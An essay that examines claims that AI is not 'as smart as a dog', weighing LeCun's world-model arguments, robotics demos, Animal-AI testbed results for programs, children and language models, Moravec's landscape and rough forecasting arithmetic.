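"As smart as a dog" is no clearer than "smarter than humans". Someone who says machines aren't as smart as a dog may mean that machines want nothing, don't understand how objects behave, take too long to learn or can't control a body. Engineers could fix any one of these problems without fixing the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### What Fish's dog wants

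In a 2015 Weird Things essay, Greg Fish contrasts his dog Seamus with his laptop. Seamus, a former stray, takes only chewy, gamey treats, chooses his friends carefully and complains if he sits on command and gets nothing. He misses his owners when they go out, whereas the laptop "couldn't give less of a damn" whether anybody is home.

A dog can have preferences and attachments that a laptop lacks without being better at solving problems. Only one of Fish's stories clearly involves a problem. Fish throws treats to lure Seamus somewhere the dog doesn't want to go. If Seamus has seen the trick before, he looks at Fish and steps back, because he has learned where the treats lead. Fish accepts that engineers could build a robot copy of Seamus with the same personality, but he sees no point in doing so because people build computers to solve problems. His essay gives no reason to expect capable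 machines to arrive either early or late.

A machine without desires might learn more slowly, because it has no reason to explore. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Google's James Manyika, Yann LeCun describes how eight-month-olds learn about gravity by throwing toys from their highchairs one after another and watching them fall. He explains curiosity as taking actions whose results one can't yet predict, then correcting the prediction. If he is right, engineers could make a machine curious without giving it a dog's affections.

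Fish also writes that Seamus "can pass the mirror test". Usually, a researcher secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether it uses a mirror to find the mark on itself. Fish describes no such trial, and published research contradicts his claim. The psychologists Stephen Lea and Britta Osthaus compared dogs with other species in a 2018 review of hundreds of studies. In Scientific American's *Who's a Smart Dog?!*, Lea said that dogs apparently cannot use tools or show self-awareness, though he invited colleagues to find a dog that would prove him wrong. The dog researcher Alexandra Horowitz also wrote in 2017 that dogs had not passed the mirror test. In her smell-based version, dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when she had added another odour to it, so they may recognise their own scent.

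The mirror test would be a poor way to compare dogs with machines, because a programmer could make a robot pass by storing a picture of the robot and having the program look for differences between the picture and the reflection.

### LeCun's cat

LeCun's comparison is about understanding the physical world. In a February 2023 post, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached the human level. He wrote "We are nowhere near that" and said a house cat had far more common sense than any large language model. At a conference in Paris later in 2023, he said that AI could pass the bar exam but could not learn to load a dishwasher. According to TheWrap, he concluded that something big was missing even for "dog intelligence".

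In 2024 he added some arithmetic. He gave a cat 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each:

800 million × 2,000 = 1.6 trillion synapses

By unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 consisted of eight networks with 220 billion parameters each:

8 × 220 billion = 1.76 trillion parameters

LeCun asked why such systems were not as smart as a cat if they were already the size of a cat's brain, and answered that they lacked something conceptually big. His argument is the same as the one about the laptop and the dog, except that it compares synapses instead of operations per second.

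LeCun's numerical comparison is weak. IBM's 2009 cat-scale simulation had nearly 9 trillion synapses, more than five times LeCun's figure for a cat. Language Log objected that a synapse, together with the branching cells it connects, is much more complicated than a parameter. Readers added that most of a cat's neurons control its body and process sights and sounds, which a language model does not need to do. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that LeCun meant neural networks in general, which have long handled images and sound and increasingly control robots, but he thought capable robot cats were "still a ways off".

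LeCun's claim had changed little by 2026. He told Manyika that current systems do not come close to the intelligence of animals, "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him in April calling them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, so critics can't easily dismiss him as an outsider. He also has a financial interest in the argument, because he chairs AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models. Many of those who disagree with him work for companies that sell language models.

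### What a world model does

LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen if it acts in a certain way. In symbols:

next state = f(current state, action)

Suppose a cat wants to reach a shelf 1.5 metres high. Its world model predicts that a gentle jump will carry it up 1 metre and a hard one 1.6 metres, so it chooses the hard jump without having to fall first. For a longer task, a planner can feed each predicted state back into the model and search for a series of actions that reaches the goal. LeCun believes that people plan this way in new situations, whereas developers must train a language model for every kind of situation it will face.

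He had expected machines to learn world models by predicting video, but text turned out to be much easier. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can give each possible next token a probability. But even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^4,096 possible versions, or about 10^9,864. Nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to so many images, and most of their detail can't be predicted anyway.

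LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the network turns the input into a summary that leaves out unpredictable detail, and another part predicts the next summary. He compares this with the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Training can go wrong if the network learns to produce the same summary for every input, which makes its predictions always right but useless.

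At Brown, LeCun said that almost no system that acts can predict the results of its actions. That seems too strong for 2026, because GPT-6 Astra did so in the maze game with guards. However, a maze with fixed rules is much simpler than a kitchen, and LeCun's complaint is mainly about settings like kitchens.

### Learning quickly

*Mark Cuban says his puppy is ‘smarter than AI is today’* (Berger, 2024) reports the investor's claim that his small Australian shepherd, Tucks, would quickly work out a new situation, while a phone with AI on it, shown a video, would have no clue. Cuban expected this to remain true for at least a decade.

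Quick adaptation to something new is close to what Chollet calls intelligence, so Cuban chose a good standard, but he didn't describe a particular situation or a way to score the dog. He also said that if he were blind, he would trust a guide dog more than a self-driving car to take him three blocks. This shows which one he trusts, but the two do different jobs, since a guide dog leads its owner on foot, even through a shop, and a car drives passengers across a city. Berger notes that Waymo's driverless cars were giving 50,000 rides a week in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco at the time, while US regulators were investigating 22 reported accidents.

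LeCun has also used driving as an example of quick learning. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports a speech in India in which he asked why machines could win mathematical olympiads when nobody had a domestic robot, or a car that could learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old does. He said that developers have millions of hours of recorded driving, but that imitation alone has still not been enough.

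But before her first lesson, the teenager has already had about 100,000 hours of seeing, moving and judging distances, assuming 16 waking hours a day. The 20 hours add only one five-thousandth to that. Even counting all of her experience, she has needed far fewer than millions of hours, so LeCun's point still holds, though less strongly. It is also about people rather than dogs, which cannot learn to drive at all, even with years of experience of the physical world.

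### Using a body

LeCun's example of loading a dishwasher has become a poor one. Since September 2025, the robotics company Figure has released videos of its humanoid robot doing this. The company's videos show that the robot has succeeded at least once, but not how often it fails or how well it would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, addressed the problem of unfamiliar kitchens in April 2025 with a model called π0.5. Its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The company varied the number of training homes and found that a robot trained in about 100 homes did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This is some of the best evidence that robots can use a skill in new surroundings, though the tasks were household chores of the kind the robots had practised.

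Researchers at Meta, including LeCun, tested a world model on robots in June 2025. They trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. They installed it on arms in two laboratories where it had not been trained and gave it pictures of the result they wanted. The model predicted the effects of different movements and chose the one that would bring the scene closest to the picture. It picked up an object and put it down in the right place 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the object.

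Those 62 hours are about the length of a driving course, which supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn a skill quickly if it already has a world model. But the machine still fails on every third or fourth attempt, far more often than a healthy dog drops its ball, so dogs remain well ahead in physical skill.

### Tests borrowed from animal laboratories

Anecdotes about pets lack the controls that animal researchers use. A researcher has to rule out smell, luck and earlier training before concluding that a chick remembers a hidden object. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) adapted dozens of such experiments for machines in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*.

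A program controls a ball in a simulated arena with realistic gravity and collisions. It sees the arena from the ball's position and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Green and yellow balls serve as food, and the program passes a test if it collects enough food before time runs out. There are 900 tests, made up of three versions of each of 300 tasks. In the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, 60 teams had four months to train programs without seeing the tests.

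The organisers also wrote a very simple program for comparison. It added up the food-coloured pixels on the left and right of its view and steered towards the food. The table gives its results in six of the twelve categories, next to the best result by any entry that beat it overall:

| Category | What the program has to do | Simple program | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible options | 72.5% | 88.4% |
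| Delayed gratification | Leave some food now to get more later | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Detours | Move away from food to get round a barrier | 0% | 31.1% |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where unseen food must be | 0% | 25.9% |
| Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 0% | 25.6% |
| Tool use | Use one object to reach another | 0.8% | 9.5% |

A program can pass most Y-mazes by steering towards a colour, so passing them doesn't show animal-like understanding. The other categories are more informative. Chicks a few days old can keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, but the best program did so in only about a quarter of the tests.

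Some of the successes were also less impressive than they looked. The winning team gave its program a small reward for moving upwards during training, so it headed for ramps, which helps when there is food at the top. Many programs missed food in the upper half of their view because their designers had trained them mainly with food on the ground.

The closest thing to a direct comparison with dogs is a set of escape tests based on Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats, dogs and chicks, in which the animal starts in a confined space with food outside. According to the Animal-AI Olympics website, the best programs passed 9 of 18 such tests. They did better at reaching food inside a cylinder, where the best program passed 7 of 9 tests. The cylinder task is a standard test of self-control because an animal that sees food through a transparent wall has to stop pushing at the wall and go round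 to the open end.

We still cannot say how far these programs were behind a dog, because the dogs took the original tests and the programs took simulated versions that differed in realism. An animal also arrives at the laboratory already able to see and move and wanting food, whereas the programs had to learn everything from coloured pixels. But researchers often count only an animal's first attempt, while the teams could train their programs in the arena for months.

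*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version with more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone. In one of them, the program cannot move while a green ball drops behind a wall, and must then find it. With so many variations, researchers can check whether a program remembers the ball or has only learned a route. The paper reports that some experiments in the arena were still too hard for the best systems.

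### Children and language models in the arena

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from the competition on 40 of the same tasks. The children watched a two-minute video, practised as much as they liked and then played online with the arrow keys. They averaged 61% of the available points, against 34% for the programs. The two best programs scored about 49%, better than roughly a fifth of the children.

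The children and the programs did about equally well at finding food in an open arena and choosing between visible options. The children were clearly better at the other eight levels, and at least six children solved each task. Irrelevant changes also affected the children less. The programs did much worse at walking to food when the walls and floor had unusual colours, which suggests they had learned a shortcut tied to the usual colours.

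The gap partly reflects the test conditions. Children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and their results fell into two loose groups related to how often they played games with a joystick. Age made little difference. In some tasks a program did better than the average child. One task required players to leave a piece of food alone until two more had rolled down a ramp, and the program ironbar waited while most children did not.

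In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena. Each language model received a picture and replied with short commands, such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward ten steps". It could also write down its reasoning. Each model tried the same 40 tasks as the children, three times each.

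The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels and very few on the others. They did not beat the ten best competition programs on any level. The children did better than the models on every level, though only slightly where nearly everyone struggled. Mecattaf and colleagues then gave the models a worked example with pictures, to match the children's video, and repeated the three easiest levels. This made little difference overall. GPT-4o improved on two levels, and on the level with obstacles it reached the lower part of the children's range, while Gemini got worse.

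The controls seriously handicapped the models. A model saw nothing while it carried out a command, so if it turned all the way round, it could miss food that had been beside it. The models often aimed slightly off, walked past the food and had to come back. To save money, the researchers allowed at most 30 sets of commands per attempt. Unlike the children, the models also could not carry over what they had learned from one task to the next.

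A model might therefore score poorly because it could not find the hidden food or only because it could not steer. The software that connects a model to the game can change its score a great deal, as with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The models in the arena date from the first half of 2024, so their scores are good evidence for what LeCun said that year but weak evidence for what he said in 2026.

### Why there is no single ladder

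The physicist Michio Kaku has long compared the most advanced robots to cockroaches. He expects them to become as intelligent as mice, then rabbits, then dogs or cats, and finally monkeys, an order that seems natural because it ends close to humans.

In a 1969 paper subtitled "Why there is no theory in comparative psychology", William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised psychologists for comparing fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if these were stages on the way to humans. Living species are the tips of a branching tree. Dogs are not our ancestors, and their line has been evolving for as long as ours since the two separated. No human ancestor was "at dog level", so there is no reason to think a machine has to pass through that level.

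How dogs rank against other animals depends on the ability compared. Dogs are good at following a pointing hand or a human gaze, but Lea and Osthaus found in their review that bottlenose dolphins and grey seals are just as good. Dogs can tell identical twins apart by smell, which people cannot do. Some crows use tools, and no study in the review showed a dog doing so, but a crow may well rank below a dog on smell. Birds also lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, but they evolved a different structure that seems to perform many of the same functions.

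Lea explains much of what dogs do by the groups they belong to. They are carnivores, their ancestors hunted together, and people have domesticated them. None of this applies to a language model, which learned from text that humans wrote about their own concerns, so we should expect its strengths to differ from a dog's.

This objection is strong against Kaku's sequence and LeCun's 2023 post, which put cats and dogs before humans without naming an ability. It is weaker against what LeCun told Manyika, because there he named physical understanding and planning, and animals and machines can be ranked on a single ability. For example, the programs of 2019 were worse than young chicks at keeping track of hidden objects, as far as the two can be compared.

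LeCun himself rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. In the same conversation, he argued that human intelligence is "very specialized" and that evolution shaped it for survival. He pointed out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, so human intelligence is hardly general. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that machines must reach cat level first, unless human abilities depend on those a cat has.

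### From a dog to a date

Some critics argue that machines will not surpass humans for a long time because they cannot yet match a dog. These critics assume that machines will gain abilities in the same order that evolution produced them. Animals could see, move and hunt hundreds of millions of years before anyone proved a theorem. If machines had to follow the same order, a machine that could not match a dog would still have to gain every distinctively human ability.

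Moravec expected nearly the reverse. He argued that people are good at tasks that have long mattered for survival and bad at the rest, while a computer's potential extends evenly over all tasks. In his landscape of human competence, theorem proving is in the foothills with chess, and hand-eye coordination is on the high peaks. A machine should therefore become a good mathematician long before it can catch a ball as well as a dog can.

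Machines' progress in mathematics has supported his view, since it came while robots were still learning to put cups down in the right place. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, had risen from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%. The figures are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

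Moravec's landscape is less accurate elsewhere. He also placed social interaction on the peaks, but chatbots could hold a fluent conversation before robots could reliably tidy a room. He gave no independent way to measure a task's height, so people can easily call a task low ground once a machine can do it.

If Moravec is roughly right, machines will acquire the skills we share with dogs last. By the time a robot could do everything a dog does, machines would already have surpassed us at most desk work, and the remaining step to human level would be short. The critic would then be wrong about what the comparison with dogs shows. In 1998, Moravec expected machines to match even the human abilities hardest for them within half a century.

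Whether a robot's clumsiness matters to a forecast also depends on what "human level" means in that forecast. A machine that matches people at everything must be able to cross a cluttered room and catch a ball. But many current forecasts are about software engineering or mainly non-physical occupations, and clumsiness has no direct bearing on those dates.

### How far apart the rungs would be

Even someone who thinks intelligence can be ranked on a single scale needs to know how far apart the levels are. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander's 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, begins with Yudkowsky's argument that people misjudge these distances. By almost any biological measure, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vastly larger than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, but we think of the two as similar. An AI that took ten years to get from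 the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might therefore get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's in a day.

The AI researcher Katja Grace had found evidence against this. Chess programs took about fifty years to progress from the level of the worst human players to that of the best, and similar progress took decades in many other fields. Alexander considered several explanations. Brains may be so specialised that most people use only a small fraction of their capacity to play chess, like a child with a powerful gaming computer who can only do sums on a calculator built inside Minecraft. Or a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that on average it seems human for a long time.

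He thought the best explanation was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. He tried a rough measure, the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for a mouse, 2.5 for a chimpanzee and 7.5 for a human.

These numbers can support either side. Suppose that AI takes 20 years to get from mouse to chimpanzee. If it gains the same amount every year, it has risen by 2 points in that time and needs another 50 years to rise by the 5 points that separate chimpanzees from humans. If it grows by the same percentage every year, it has grown fivefold and now has to grow only threefold, which takes

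20 × log 3 / log 5 = 13.7 years

The same ladder implies a wait of either 50 or 14 years, depending on how progress works, and nobody has measured AI's progress in units of brain size. Alexander saw reasons for both slow and fast progress. If the range of human intelligence is wide, AI could take a long time to cross it. But evolution made our ancestors much more intelligent quite quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists.

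Grace's data are the best support for the critic's expectation of a long wait, since they show that reaching the bottom of the human range can be a long way from reaching the top. But they can't be applied to dogs, because, as Alexander remarked of mice, animals can't play chess, so there is no animal level of play from which to start measuring progress.

### LeCun's best reply

LeCun could accept that machines learned mathematics before they learned to see like a cat without giving up his deeper claim, which is about what intelligence requires. He told Manyika that science depends on finding a description of reality that allows predictions, including about the effects of one's actions, and that any intelligent system must be able to do this.

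He can also explain why machines succeeded early in mathematics. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can produce many attempts and learn from those that work without waiting for a person to judge them. Most questions have no such check, so developers pay experts to write or rate answers, and the experts can never cover every question that users might ask. On this view, success in mathematics is weak evidence that a machine could run a hospital ward, and progress should slow wherever answers are expensive to check.

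The reply is serious and testable. If LeCun is right, systems built on language models should keep failing at long tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, however good they become at proofs. The evidence so far is mixed. Astra did well in unfamiliar games, but only in small ones with clear goals.

LeCun makes a good case that an intelligent system needs a model of whatever it is dealing with, but he has not shown that it must model the physical world first. By his own definition, a world model only has to predict how a state will change after an action. The state could be a computer program and the action an edit, or the state could be a company's accounts. A machine might model these well without knowing how far a cat can jump. He also has not shown that a machine cannot learn enough about the physical world from the kinds of text, pictures and video that language models learn from.

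Even if physical understanding is necessary, the argument does not yield a date, because nobody knows how long machines will take to acquire it. V-JEPA 2 could be an early step of many or one of the last few. LeCun forecast at Brown that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence, but would not have reached it. His reason was that AI had always proved harder than expected over the past 70 years.
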